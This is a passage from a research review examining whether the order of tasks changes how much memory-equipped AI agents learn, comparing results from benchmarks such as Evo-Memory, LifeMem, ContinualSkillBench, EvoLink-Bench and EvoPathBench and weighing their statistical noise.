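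The stored attempts end up the same in any order, and the agent retrieves them by similarity, so order should matter mainly through the clusters and the skills written from them. Another test by Qiu and colleagues supports this. With stored attempts but no skills, GPT-4o-mini scored 42.8 and DeepSeek 47.1. Adding skills raised these scores by about a point in the grouped order, but in the random order the versions with skills scored about 3 points below the attempts-only scores. Skills written from badly sorted clusters may have been worse than no skills, although confirming this would require an attempts-only test in random order.

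Results were less consistent for two other methods that turn attempts into general lessons or skills. When the order was random, ExpeL lost 2.5 points with GPT-4o-mini and 3.3 with DeepSeek, while AutoSkill lost 1.1 with GPT-4o-mini and gained 1.3 with DeepSeek.

The grouped order also runs roughly from easy to hard within each pair of similar environments, so part of its advantage could come from the curriculum. Qiu and colleagues report one score for each order, without any spread. They also tried different limits on cluster size, and GPT-4o-mini's ALFWorld score ranged from 48.5 to 58.2. The best limit, 50, gave exactly the score in the grouped column, so they evidently ran this test in the grouped order. If they chose the limit based on this test, they tuned the method to the grouped order, which could have favored it in the comparison.

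The batched order puts similar attempts together without sorting them by difficulty, which helps separate the effect of grouping from that of a curriculum. It recovered 45 percent of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and 65 percent with DeepSeek, so grouping alone seems to help LifeMem. An agent could also batch its own experiences this way, even when its tasks arrive in no useful order.

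## Evo-Memory and tests of the finished memory: does easy-first win?

DSMentor's agents generally did best with easy problems first, but hard-first scored higher in Evo-Memory, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues released in November 2025. Both results come from scores recorded while the agents were still working through the tasks. Other researchers have frozen the memory and tested it afterwards, but they used shuffled or fixed task orders, so they did not compare easy-first with hard-first. Which of the two leaves an agent more capable at the end remains an open question.

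### The two directions in Evo-Memory

Evo-Memory turns existing datasets into task streams. To compare easy-first and hard-first orders, Wei and colleagues tested three ways of using memory on ALFWorld (134 household chores) and ScienceWorld (90 simulated science tasks). ExpRecent shows the agent condensed records of its latest tasks. ExpRAG shows it the stored attempts most similar to the current task, four by default. ReMem also retrieves similar attempts, but lets the agent pause before any action to reason or to discard those that seem unhelpful.

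The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The standard order is the single order that Wei and colleagues used in their main experiments.

| Method | ALFWorld: standard | Easy first | Hard first | ScienceWorld: standard | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 66 | 66 | 72 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| ExpRAG | 74 | 77 | 87 | 46 | 37 | 51 |
| ReMem | 92 | 91 | 94 | 62 | 63 | 68 |

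The baseline scored 50 percent on ALFWorld and 32 percent on ScienceWorld. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent got the same scores in the main experiments, so all the rows presumably come from that model.

Hard-first beat easy-first in five of the six comparisons, and it also beat the standard order in five. Easy-first stayed within three points of the standard order, except on ScienceWorld, where ExpRAG scored nine points lower. But Wei and colleagues do not explain how they rated difficulty. This is a serious gap because some ratings in the DSMentor experiments produced an easy-first order that did worse than a random one.

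Evo-Memory also reports no error bars or number of runs. If the tasks were independent, ExpRAG's average 12-point lead for hard-first order would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, so it is probably not luck. ReMem's average 4-point lead is much less convincing, with a standard error of about 3.9 points. As with SMITH, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

*EASE* (2026) shows roughly how much ALFWorld scores vary when tasks are unsorted. Its agent used the small model Qwen3-8B, with a second, trained model managing its skills. The agent worked through the same 120 tasks in six different orders, starting each time with an empty memory, and solved between 54.2 and 57.5 percent. This 3.3-point range is slightly wider than ReMem's 3-point difference between easy-first and hard-first orders on ALFWorld.

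Wei and colleagues present ReMem as robust to whether tasks run from easy to hard or from hard to easy. It was less sensitive to order than ExpRAG, but no less sensitive than ExpRecent, whose average changed by only 2.5 points. ReMem also had little room to improve on ALFWorld, where it already solved 91 percent of the tasks in easy-first order. Switching to hard-first order cut its failures there from 9 to 6 percent, a reduction of one third. ExpRAG's failures fell from 23 to 13 percent, a reduction of 43 percent, so the two methods differ less in relative terms than in raw scores.

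### Do hard tasks teach more?

Wei and colleagues suggest that successful attempts at harder tasks are more useful for other tasks. This is plausible, since the record of a long chore can include all the steps of a shorter one. For example, an agent that has learned to find an egg, heat it and put it on a table already knows most of what it needs to find an egg.

The stream score can favor hard-first for another reason, however. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Let $e_0$ and $h_0$ be the success rates on the easy and hard halves when each comes first, and let $e_H$ and $h_E$ be the rates when each comes second. The hard-first score minus the easy-first score is

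$$\frac{h_0+e_H}{2}-\frac{e_0+h_E}{2}=\frac{(e_H-e_0)-(h_E-h_0)}{2}.$$

A hard-first order scores higher if the easy tasks gain more from coming second than the hard tasks do. This could be because hard tasks teach more, or because easy tasks need less help to solve. A hint may be enough for a task the agent could nearly do alone, while no stored attempt helps with a task far beyond its ability. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could build one memory from the easy half and another from the hard half, then test both on the same new tasks.

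For ExpRAG, a 12-point lead would require the easy tasks' gain to exceed the hard tasks' gain by 24 points. This is possible only if the agent can already solve a fair number of hard tasks without help.

Starting with hard tasks also produces more early failures, which can hurt later performance if they enter the memory. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of storing failed attempts along with successful ones, using the standard task order. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59 to 25 percent. With Claude, it rose slightly on ALFWorld, from 74 to 76 percent, but fell on ScienceWorld from 46 to 27 percent. ReMem's success rate on ALFWorld fell less, by 9 points with Gemini and not at all with Claude. Hard-first would be riskier still without the benchmark's correctness signal, because the agent might store its early failures as successes.

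The benchmark gives less support to the idea that varied tasks teach more. ReMem gained more on datasets whose tasks resembled one another, and the correlation between similarity and gain was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only about ten datasets, the figure for Claude could be due to chance. The datasets also differ in much besides variety. Those with similar tasks include household chores and planning puzzles, while those with varied tasks include graduate-level science questions, where a past answer may be of little use anyway.

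### Leaving out tasks that add little

If easy or repetitive tasks teach little, an agent should be able to skip many of them. In *Learning What to Learn*, a paper for an agent-memory workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that redundant or overly simple examples bring diminishing returns. They used AppWorld and ACE, the method that adds advice to a growing playbook. ACE can gain a lot from AppWorld's training tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the method, reports an average improvement of 14.8 percent on AppWorld even without access to correct answers.

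Zhang and colleagues matched the performance of the full training set using about 30 percent of its tasks, carefully selected. This fits *Daedalus*, where the first few practice sessions helped most. Zhang's result supports the claim that many tasks are redundant, but it does not establish that the easy tasks are the redundant ones. A subset that kept one easy task of each kind and dropped the repeats could do just as well.

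They also report that task order "measurably affects learning outcomes", but their abstract doesn't give the size of the effect or say which order worked best. The finding therefore supports neither easy-first nor hard-first ordering.

*GEPA-Curator* (2026) measures the effect of choosing tasks, but not of sorting a fixed set. It builds on GEPA, which improves an agent's prompt by having a model reflect on past attempts. Letting a model choose which failures to learn from raised the score over plain GEPA by 8.9 points on AppWorld, but by only 1.4 on GitLab tasks. On AppWorld's two test sets, this selection scored 46.9 and 27.7 percent, while a curriculum based on a numerical rule scored 48.6 and 30.2. The standard deviations over five evaluations were about two points, so the simpler rule did at least as well there.

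Redundant tasks can distort a stream score because they count as much as any others. After an agent has learned all it can from one kind of task, it may meet fifty more of that kind, and their results then make up much of the average. A frozen-memory test avoids this if the evaluator chooses the test tasks separately.

### Finished memories after five shuffles

Chen and colleagues also used their frozen-memory test with five shuffled orders to evaluate Janus, a controller that can reject changes to an agent's memory. They ran Janus with two update methods, ExpeL and DC-RS. DC-RS is a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet in which the model keeps rewriting a short document of advice.

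After each task, the update method proposes a new memory $\widehat{M}_t$ to replace the old one, $M_{t-1}$. An encoder $\phi$ turns each memory's text into a vector, and Janus computes the direction of the change and a running average of past changes:

$$z_t=\phi(\widehat{M}_t)-\phi(M_{t-1}),\qquad m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,z_t.$$

If the cosine of the angle between $z_t$ and $m_{t-1}$ is negative, the proposed change goes against the recent trend, so Janus tests the old and new memories on up to 25 earlier tasks and keeps the one that scores better. Twelve of these tasks represent everything the agent has seen, eight are tasks whose results changed with the memory in earlier comparisons, and five are recent. If the cosine is not negative, Janus accepts the new memory without a test.

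Chen and colleagues report that Janus raised the scores of both update methods across the five orders, with less variation between orders. They plot the spread but give no figures for it. With five orders per condition, the standard deviation would have to fall to about a third of its size before chance became an unlikely explanation, assuming roughly normal scores. The model's output was also partly random, so two memories built in the same order could differ. Rebuilding the memory several times in each order would show how much of the spread comes from order.

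HumanEval leaves little room for an order effect anyway. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 90.3 percent of the test problems without memory, 93.2 percent with DC-RS and 91.2 percent with ExpeL. Adding Janus brought both methods to 93.9 percent. HumanEval has 164 problems. If the test used all 114 that had not gone into building the memory, each problem counted for 0.9 percentage points, and adding Janus solved about one more problem with DC-RS and three more with ExpeL.

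The gains were larger on average over six datasets, at 3.7 points for DC-RS and 3.2 for ExpeL with the same model. Some of the gain may depend on tuning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Janus raised the DC-RS score from 73.4 to 81.5 percent, but the score ranged from 72.8 to 82.1 percent when Chen and colleagues varied the number of comparison tasks or the threshold for running a comparison.

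The updates that Janus rejected help explain why task order can affect the finished memory. In one run, DC-RS's memory contained advice on using software for robotics. After a task about classifying news articles, DC-RS produced a new memory made up almost entirely of advice on text classification. Janus compared the two and kept the old memory because the new one lowered the score from 58.3 to 25.0 percent. Without such a check, the last few tasks can largely determine what the agent remembers.

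In another case, ExpeL proposed adding the true statement that the product of three consecutive positive integers is divisible by 6. The score fell from 11 to 8 correct answers out of 15 (73.3 to 53.3 percent), and Janus rejected the update. A difference of three answers could easily be luck, so Janus may sometimes reject a harmless update or accept a bad one.

### Following the memory along the stream

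In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong and colleagues argue that neither the average over the stream nor the score of the final memory is enough to judge a method. They propose several more measures and apply them to eight versions of memory on up to six datasets. They tested all the versions on the same fixed task order and caution that other orders could give different results.

Their clearest finding is that gains during the stream often disappear on new tasks. With Qwen3-8B, 39 of the 44 combinations of method and dataset beat the no-memory baseline during the stream. When the same agents used their final memories on held-out tasks, only 18 beat the baseline, six matched it and 20 did worse.

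Individual comparisons are less reliable. ExpeL with repeated tries did far better than the baseline during the ALFWorld stream, but on the held-out chores it scored 62.5 percent, below the baseline's 75.0. There were only 24 held-out chores, so the gap is three tasks. The baseline itself rose from 52.9 percent during the stream to 75.0 on the held-out chores, which suggests that these chores were easier and left less for memory to improve.

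Memories carried over poorly to other subjects. Those built from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, raised scores only slightly on the AIME mathematics competition and lowered them below the baseline on physics questions.

To see what happens within a stream, Dong and colleagues track the agent's cumulative accuracy $\overline{A}(\tau)$, the share of the first $\tau$ tasks that it solved. The *peak-to-end drop* is the highest value this reaches minus its value after the last task, $T$:

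$$\mathrm{PED}=\max_{\tau}\overline{A}(\tau)-\overline{A}(T).$$

They treat a large drop as a sign that the agent got worse after a strong start. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, Agent Workflow Memory dropped by 48.6 points and ExpeL with repeated tries by 12.2. These drops can be compared because both methods were given the same tasks in the same order.

Task order alone, though, can cause a drop in cumulative accuracy. Suppose an agent without memory solves 90 percent of 50 easy tasks and 50 percent of 50 hard ones. Its cumulative accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent if the easy tasks come first. If the hard tasks come first, it rises from 50 to 70 percent, which looks like learning even though the agent learns nothing in either order. Evaluators comparing easy-first and hard-first orders should therefore subtract a no-memory agent's curve on the same order from the memory agent's curve before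 interpreting the result.

*Backward transfer* avoids this problem by returning to the same task with a later memory. It is the average change in accuracy on past tasks after $t$ more updates:

$$\mathrm{BWT}(t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(x_\tau;M_{\tau+t})-\mathrm{Acc}(x_\tau;M_\tau)\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(x;M)$ is 1 if the agent solves task $x$ with memory $M$ and 0 if it fails. Even after just one update, which added the task and its feedback to memory, the improvement was often below 5 points and sometimes negative. Many updates evidently contained little that the agent could use, even on the task that prompted them. Over more updates, the benefit fluctuated or shrank for most methods.

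*Forgetting* is the best result on a past task at any check so far minus the result at the latest check, averaged over tasks. Dong and colleagues found that it generally grew with further updates. Part of that growth comes from the measure itself, because the model's output is random and the best of several attempts tends to look better than the last. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task at each check, expected forgetting is 0.25 after two checks and 0.47 after five, even though its ability never changes. Repeating the checks with an unchanged memory would show how much of the measured forgetting is real.

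### Direction and the finished memory

The task order with the higher stream score does not necessarily produce the better finished memory. The result probably depends on how the agent stores its experience. If ExpRAG keeps every successful attempt, its memory after the ALFWorld stream would hold about 117 successes in the hard-first order and 103 in the easy-first order, based on the success rates in Evo-Memory. But the extra successes might be solutions to easy tasks that the agent could have solved anyway.

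When a method keeps rewriting a short document, the latest tasks may influence it more than earlier ones. An easy-first stream ends with the hard tasks, so its finished memory would tend to contain more advice about them. A hard-first stream could produce higher scores during the stream and still end with advice mostly about easy tasks. The grouped order in *LifeMem* ran partly from easy to hard and produced a better finished memory, but much of that advantage came from the grouping.

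A direct test would build memories in easy-first, hard-first and several shuffled orders, freeze them, and test each on the same new tasks, scoring easy and hard tasks separately. The hard tasks matter most for an argument that an agent cannot do a dangerous task, because an agent that has improved only on easy tasks may still be unable to do the dangerous one.

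## Benchmarks that build the order in: ContinualSkillBench, EvoLink-Bench and others

Some benchmarks make task order part of their design. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges tasks so that earlier ones can prepare the agent for later ones, and *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) varies how far apart related tasks come. Neither paper reports scores that separate the effect of order from the effect of memory. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did run the same tasks in several orders. In its small test, reversing the order of five tasks moved the best of three methods to last place.

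### Fixed sequences and repeated tasks

LifelongAgentBench (2025) presents its tasks in a single fixed order. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the agent works with databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs (stores of linked facts), and many tasks require the same small skills. The environment resets between tasks, but the agent can reuse records of its earlier successes. Memory is therefore the only way one task can affect another, unlike in Voyager's Minecraft world or on WebArena's sites. An evaluator can isolate the gain from memory on this sequence, but cannot tell whether another order would make that gain larger or smaller.

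SEA-Eval (2026) varies how closely the tasks are related. It uses repeated tasks to measure how much an agent gains from recent experience, and unrelated tasks to measure whether its performance stays stable. If an agent improves only on the repeated tasks, its memory helps only with close matches. This comparison tests similarity rather than order, because the repeated and unrelated tasks are different tasks. Shuffling the repeated tasks would not test order either, because they are copies of one task.

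StreamBench (2024) comes closer to testing order because it runs agents on the same tasks in five random orders. This measures how much scores vary between orders, but not whether an order chosen to help the agent would improve them.

### How ContinualSkillBench orders its tasks

To build such an order, Guan and colleagues collected about 30,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and chose 100 in each of five domains: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. They used a language model to list the skills required for each task and give an initial rating of its difficulty.

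For each domain, GPT-5.4 then judged 200 pairs of tasks. It answered yes, partial or no to whether doing the first task would give an agent skills useful for the second, and to the same question with the tasks swapped. Only a "yes" added an arrow to the directed graph of tasks, pointing from the helpful task to the one it helps.

The sorting procedure groups the tasks by difficulty and removes any arrow that points from a harder group to an easier one. It then orders each group with a greedy version of Kahn's algorithm, a standard method for ordering a graph's nodes so that every arrow points forward. At each step, it considers the tasks with no incoming arrows from unplaced tasks and picks the one with the most outgoing arrows. If a loop leaves no such task, it picks the one with the most outgoing arrows among all the remaining tasks. Finally, it joins the groups from easy to hard.

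The following example is invented, though its tasks resemble some in the finance domain.

| Task | Group | Judged to help |
|---|---|---|
| Currency: convert an amount into dollars | Easy | Capital |
| Cash: find a company's cash balance in a table | Easy | Growth, Liquidity, Capital |
| Growth: calculate percentage growth from a table | Easy | Cash, Capital |
| Liquidity: judge whether a company can pay its short-term debts | Hard | Cash, Capital |
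| Capital: write a program that calculates the cost of capital | Hard | None |

The procedure first removes the arrow from Liquidity to Cash because it runs from a hard task to an easy one. Among the easy tasks, Currency goes first because it has no incoming arrow. Cash and Growth point to each other, so the procedure breaks the loop by picking Cash, which has three outgoing arrows, before Growth, which has two. Among the hard tasks, Capital must come after Liquidity. The final order is Currency, Cash, Growth, Liquidity, Capital.

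Cash helps the most other tasks but comes second, after a task that helps only one. If GPT-5.4 had rated Growth as only partially helpful to Cash, Cash would have gone first. Such loops are probably common, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to check whether two tasks practise the same skill, in which case each helps the other. The procedure breaks a loop only when no free task remains, so within a difficulty group, a task with no known connection to any other goes ahead of two tasks that help each other.

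The graphs are also sparse. A hundred tasks make 4,950 pairs, and GPT-5.4 evaluated only about 4 percent of them. It answered yes between 76 times (mathematics) and 121 times (healthcare), so each task had about one outgoing arrow on average before the procedure removed those from hard tasks to easy ones. The difficulty groups must therefore determine much of the sequence, which makes it closer to an easy-first curriculum than to one based on a full account of which tasks help which.

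Two people checked 400 of the judgments in finance and law and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89 percent. Their sample contained few negative answers. In finance, GPT-5.4 had answered no in 192 of its 400 judgments, but in only 17 of the 200 that the people checked. The check therefore provides little evidence about dependencies that GPT-5.4 missed. More fundamentally, both the people and the model were predicting that one task would help with another. Testing that prediction would require running agents on the second task with and without the first in memory.

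### Does the order put related tasks together?

To see whether the finished sequences offer chances to reuse skills, Guan and colleagues measured *local skill coverage*. For the task at position $i$, this is

$$C_i=\frac{\text{core skills of task } i \text{ that also occur in the previous five tasks}}{\text{all core skills of task } i}.$$

The open model Qwen3-32B listed each task's core skills without access to the task's position in the order. Gemma-3-12B, another open model, identified skills that were the same under different names. Average coverage was 25.7 percent in the curated order and 20.4 percent over 10,000 random orders per domain. The difference ranged from 3.0 percentage points in healthcare to 6.4 in mathematics and was statistically significant in all five domains.

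This shows that related tasks are somewhat closer together than they would be by chance. It doesn't show that easier tasks prepare the agent for harder ones, because coverage would be nearly the same if the sequence were reversed to put hard tasks first. Suppose a skill occurs in tasks 3, 6 and 20. In the given order, its use in task 6 counts as covered because task 3 is among the previous five tasks. In reverse order, its use in task 3 counts as covered instead, so the total is still one.

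Nearness may also matter less to an agent with a skill library, because the library keeps skills no matter how long ago the agent wrote them. Over the whole history, order hardly affects coverage, because every use of a skill after the first counts as covered in any order.

### Gains in a favorable order

Guan and colleagues ran three models through each domain's sequence. On each task, the agent sees its list of skills, does the task, reads the grader's feedback, and then writes or revises skills. In the baseline, the agent's history and skill library reset before each task. The table shows the gain over that baseline in points on a scale from 0 to 100, counting only tasks where both versions produced a valid answer.

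| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | +7.0 | +4.4 | +6.0 |
| Finance | +8.2 | +12.4 | +2.2 |
| Healthcare | +2.6 | +24.0 | +18.1 |
| Office | +12.0 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Mathematics | +8.8 | +7.5 | −0.8 |

Fourteen of the 15 combinations improved, by an average of 7.8 points. With all tasks included, 13 improved, by an average of 7.1 points. Each combination was run only once, so the smallest gains are weak evidence on their own. But 15 flips of a fair coin would give at least 14 heads only about once in 2,000 tries, so the overall gain is hard to attribute to luck, even allowing for all three models having worked on the same tasks.

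The 10,000 random orders rearranged only the lists of skills, and no agent worked through the tasks in a random order. The measured gain is therefore the sum of the memory gain in a shuffled order and the order effect. DSMentor's runs in random order made it possible to separate the two. Here, the order effect could be most of the 7.8 points, zero, or negative. Measuring it would take fewer runs than in the WebArena experiment, because only the agent with memory would have to repeat the tasks. An agent that resets before every task should score the same in any order.

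Another comparison suggests that careful ordering may not be the main source of the gain. Guan and colleagues also tested an agent that kept its earlier context and feedback but could not write skills, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude in law, finance and healthcare. It averaged 58.5, compared with 58.2 for the agent with a skill library and 46.9 for the baseline. If the sequence worked mainly by letting the agent build complex skills out of simple ones, the agent with the library should have scored higher.

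Some of the gain may come from learning the form of answer the grader accepts. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32 to 86 percent, and it reached the same score with or without a library. If the agent was partly learning the answer's form, it could have done so early in almost any task order.

Even when related tasks are close together, an agent may not reuse what it learned. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills across the five domains and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, yet GPT-4o used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o stored narrow skills for single tasks instead of merging them into general ones.

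### EvoLink-Bench: tasks that need earlier results

In ContinualSkillBench, an earlier task may help with a later one, but the agent can attempt every task without it. In EvoLink-Bench, some tasks depend on earlier ones. The benchmark has one part for knowledge and one for skills.

The knowledge part has 637 tasks in 23 streams. In one example, the agent learns a standard for grading evidence and later has to grade new cases without seeing the standard again. The user then amends the standard and may later ask the agent to recall the current version. Six schedules vary the timing. In four of them, the rule and its first use are close together, the two are far apart, an early rule is recalled late, or the agent has to use the rule several times. In the other two, the agent is asked about a rule before receiving it, or is given a temporary exception that it should later ignore. When the agent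 has to recall a rule, it does so a median of 19 tasks after first learning it.

These dependencies rule out ordinary shuffling, because most random orders would make some tasks impossible. An agent must learn a rule, use it, learn the correction and recall the result in that sequence, so only one of the 24 possible orders of these four events makes sense. An evaluator can still change how far apart the events are and what comes between them.

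The skill part has 252 tasks in 18 streams. A typical stream covers three skills with five tasks each. For every skill, the agent works on four tasks and then gets a *probe*, a new task that requires the same skill. The three schedules differ in when the probes come. In the table, each letter is a task for skill A, B or C, and the last A, B and C are the probes.

| Schedule | Order of tasks | Tasks between last practice and probe (A, B, C) | Average number of earlier tasks on other skills |
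|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | AAAAA BBBBB CCCCC | 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Interleaved | ABC ABC ABC ABC ABC | 2, 2, 2 | 9 |
| Delayed | AAAA BBBB CCCC CBA | 10, 5, 0 | 9 |

The last column matters when comparing streams, because moving from blocked to interleaved changes two things. The gap before a probe is longer, and the agent has more unrelated experience when it reaches the probe. A lower score could come from either change. Interleaved and delayed streams make a better comparison for spacing, because in both, the probes come in the last three positions and follow nine unrelated tasks on average.

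Chen and colleagues do not report scores by schedule in either part, so EvoLink-Bench provides no measured effect of order, spacing or interference, although its design could support one. Breaking down the existing scores by schedule would often compare different tasks. The 252 places in the skill streams draw on 181 distinct tasks, so at least 110 of those tasks occur only once and appear under only one schedule.

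The probes are also few. Eighteen follow immediately after practice, and only 12 come after five or ten other tasks. If an agent passed about half of each group, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{18}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{12}}\approx 0.19,$$

or 19 percentage points. An evaluator would have to combine many runs or agents to detect a moderate effect of spacing.

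### What EvoLink-Bench does measure

Chen and colleagues tested five agent frameworks (the software that runs a model as an agent) with each of three models under three conditions. In Reset, the agent starts every task afresh. In Frozen, it keeps its files and state but has no separate learning step. In Evolving, it may also update its memory or skills after each task. "Frozen" describes how the agent works through the stream of tasks, so this condition is not a frozen-memory test.

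With the model GPT-6.1 Terra, all five frameworks scored 5.2 to 36.4 points higher on the knowledge tasks in Frozen than in Reset. On the skill tasks, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +8.5 points. Part of the gain on knowledge tasks follows from the design, because an agent that resets has no access to a rule it received earlier. The gain shows that keeping information helps when tasks require it, but not how much the timing of that information matters.

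The effect of the learning step is harder to measure, because scores differed even between conditions that should have been identical. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, three frameworks had no learning step switched on, so their Frozen and Evolving scores should have matched. The scores differed by 4.3 points on average and by as much as 7.7. Evolving scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, which suggests a cause other than chance, perhaps the different software versions in the runs. A fourth framework, Hermes, does have a learning step, but the available records contain no saved change. It still scored 13.9 points higher in Evolving on skill tasks with DeepSeek. An order effect of a few points would be hard to detect given these differences.

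Stream scores also differed from scores on the probes at the end of practice. With DeepSeek, the framework Adaptive Auto-Harness scored 1.2 points higher in Evolving than in Frozen over all skill tasks, but 13.3 points higher on the 30 probes. This difference is uncertain because there were only 30 probe tasks and the results come from single runs.

### Interference between trading lessons

Lin and colleagues tested finished and partly finished memories in EvoPathBench, a trading simulation based on public market data. An agent learns from five short trading episodes. Before the first episode and after each one, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent's memory and test the agent with that copy on other episodes. The score is the return on the agent's money, minus penalties for exceeding risk limits.

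In one type of stream, the agent learns from two episodes with the same market pattern, such as a steady trend, and then from three with unrelated patterns. The agent is tested on the first skill before and after the unrelated episodes to check whether the new lessons damaged it. SkillOpt, a method that revises a document of trading instructions, did worse on the second test in 20.8 percent of cases. The non-evolving baseline did worse in 23.6 percent, although it had no memory to damage. Most of SkillOpt's declines could therefore have happened without any forgetting.

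SkillOpt's losses were larger, however, averaging 1.45 points against 0.93 for the baseline when cases without a loss are counted as zero. In the worst tenth of cases, the average loss was 12.7 points against 7.5. Later lessons may therefore do serious damage in a few streams while leaving most intact. To test for an order effect, Lin and colleagues would also have to put the unrelated episodes first and compare the two finished memories.

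### The same five episodes in three orders

An additional experiment compared task orders directly, using three methods. SkillOpt saves a revised document only if it does better than the old one on test cases drawn from the agent's experience. SkillBoost writes several revisions, rejects those that worsen results on too many of these cases, and keeps the best of the rest. Consolidated Memory stores a trading rule only after two episodes have supported it.

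Each method learned from the same five episodes in the original order, in reverse, and in one other fixed order. The held-out episodes, model settings and random seeds were the same for all three orders. The table shows the gain over the non-evolving baseline, measured with the final memory frozen, apparently in percentage points of return.

| Method | Original order | Reversed | Other fixed order | Range |
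|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.4 | 1.9 |
| SkillOpt | +5.6 | −3.9 | +0.9 | 9.5 |
| SkillBoost | −0.2 | +5.9 | +0.6 | 6.1 |

Each method came first in one of the three orders. SkillOpt was best in the original order but harmful in the reversed order, so an evaluator who used only one of these orders would have reached a different conclusion depending on which they chose. All the tests used frozen memories, so these differences are in how useful the finished memory was.

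Chance in carrying out the trades probably explains little of the ranges for SkillOpt and SkillBoost, though it could easily explain the range for Consolidated Memory. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues ran one finished SkillBoost document 50 times on each of two held-out episodes. The standard deviation of its gain was 0.9 points on one and 0.5 on the other. If we use the larger figure, the difference between two orders would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}\times0.9\approx1.3$ points. The ranges for SkillOpt and SkillBoost are several times that.

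This estimate does not account for random variation in how the document is written, because the researchers fixed the random seeds but did not rebuild each memory several times in the same order. The sample is also tiny, since the table covers only three of the 120 possible orders, with ten chances to update the document in each (two passes through five episodes). In the main experiment, which covered many more streams, SkillBoost gained 0.8 points on average and SkillOpt 0.6. The order effect on such an average is probably much smaller than the ranges of six and nine points found here.

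The results also don't show that any particular kind of order is better. The three orders were not arranged by difficulty, and reversing the order made SkillOpt do worse but SkillBoost do better. The number of saved revisions doesn't explain the pattern either, since SkillOpt saved four, three and two in the three orders and did best with the most, while SkillBoost saved four, three and five and did best with the fewest.

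One possible cause is the test that decides whether to save a revision, because it uses cases the agent has already seen. Lin and colleagues describe a SkillBoost run in which, just after the market pattern changed, a proposed revision raised the score on the new task by 12.1 points but lowered the average on three earlier tasks by 2.9. SkillBoost accepts a revision only if fewer than a quarter of the tasks get worse. One of the four did, so it kept the old version. It would have accepted the revision if it had checked only the two most recent tasks. An agent that had seen the tasks in another order could have had different cases to check, and might have saved the revision.

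## Why the experiments disagree

No single cause explains the measured order effects, and several are too small to need explaining. Each effect in the table is the score for the order named first minus the score for the order named second, unless it is marked as a range.

| Experiment | Orders compared | Model | Order effect in points | Runs per order | When scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSMentor, Wang and colleagues | Easy-first, random | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Llama 3.1 70B | +1.2; +1.3 | 3 sorted, 5 random | During |
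| DSMentor | Easy-first, hard-first | Same two | +2.1; +0.7 | 3 | During |
| Evo-Memory, Wei and colleagues | Easy-first, hard-first | Presumably Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ExpRAG −12; ReMem −4; ExpRecent −2.5 | Not reported | During |
| WebArena, Ye and colleagues | Default, each of two shuffles | GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank +6.5, +5.6; Agent Workflow Memory +5.0, +4.3 | 3 | During |
| VisualWebArena, same study | Default, each of two shuffles | GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank −0.4, −0.8; Agent Workflow Memory +2.1, +1.6 | 3 | During |
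| AgentStream, Yan and colleagues | Sequential, mixed | Average of three | All methods −0.15; ACE +3.5 | 3 | During |
| ALFWorld guesses, Li and colleagues | Grouped, shuffled | GPT-4.1-mini | −4.4 | 1 | During |
| EASE | Six random orders | Qwen3-8B | Range 3.3 | 1 | During |
| LifeMem | Grouped, random | GPT-4o-mini; DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | +4.5; +3.7 | One score given | After |
| EvoPathBench, Lin and colleagues | Three fixed orders | Same in all three | Ranges: Consolidated Memory 1.9; SkillBoost 6.1; SkillOpt 9.5 | 1 | After |

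The table omits Voyager's 93 percent drop because the random tasks differed from the self-proposed ones. It also omits SMITH's gain because the task order that SMITH's was compared with is unknown.

### Differences that may be noise

In EASE, scores spanned 3.3 points across six random task orders. A difference of that size between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a systematic effect.

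AgentStream's average difference between sequential and mixed streams is smaller still, at 0.15 points. Yan and colleagues report standard deviations across seeds of 0.48 points for the sequential gain and 0.34 for the mixed one. With three seeds each, the difference is less than half its standard error. ReasoningBank's changes on VisualWebArena are about one standard error or less, and Agent Workflow Memory's losses there are under two standard errors, if scores on the different sites vary independently. Chance could also explain the differences of 4 points for ReMem and 2.5 for ExpRecent in Evo-Memory, and Consolidated Memory's range on EvoPathBench.

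That leaves the losses on WebArena, ExpRAG's 12 points, ACE's 3.5 points, the two grouping results with opposite signs, and the large swings in the trading simulation. DSMentor's average effect is small but probably real, because on StackOverflow problems it had the same sign under four different difficulty ratings.

### Prerequisites

An agent that gets a task before its prerequisite will usually fail, and in a single pass it can't try again, as in the invented example with tasks A, B and C. Minecraft tasks also have prerequisites, which very likely explains much of Voyager's drop, although the agent there often lacked a tool rather than a memory.

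Most of the comparisons in the table lack this structure. For example, an agent can attempt a household chore or a StackOverflow problem with an empty memory. Within DSEval, easy-first order helped least on the two sets with dependent problems, but this isn't a fair test because the Mentor kept each chain of dependent problems together.

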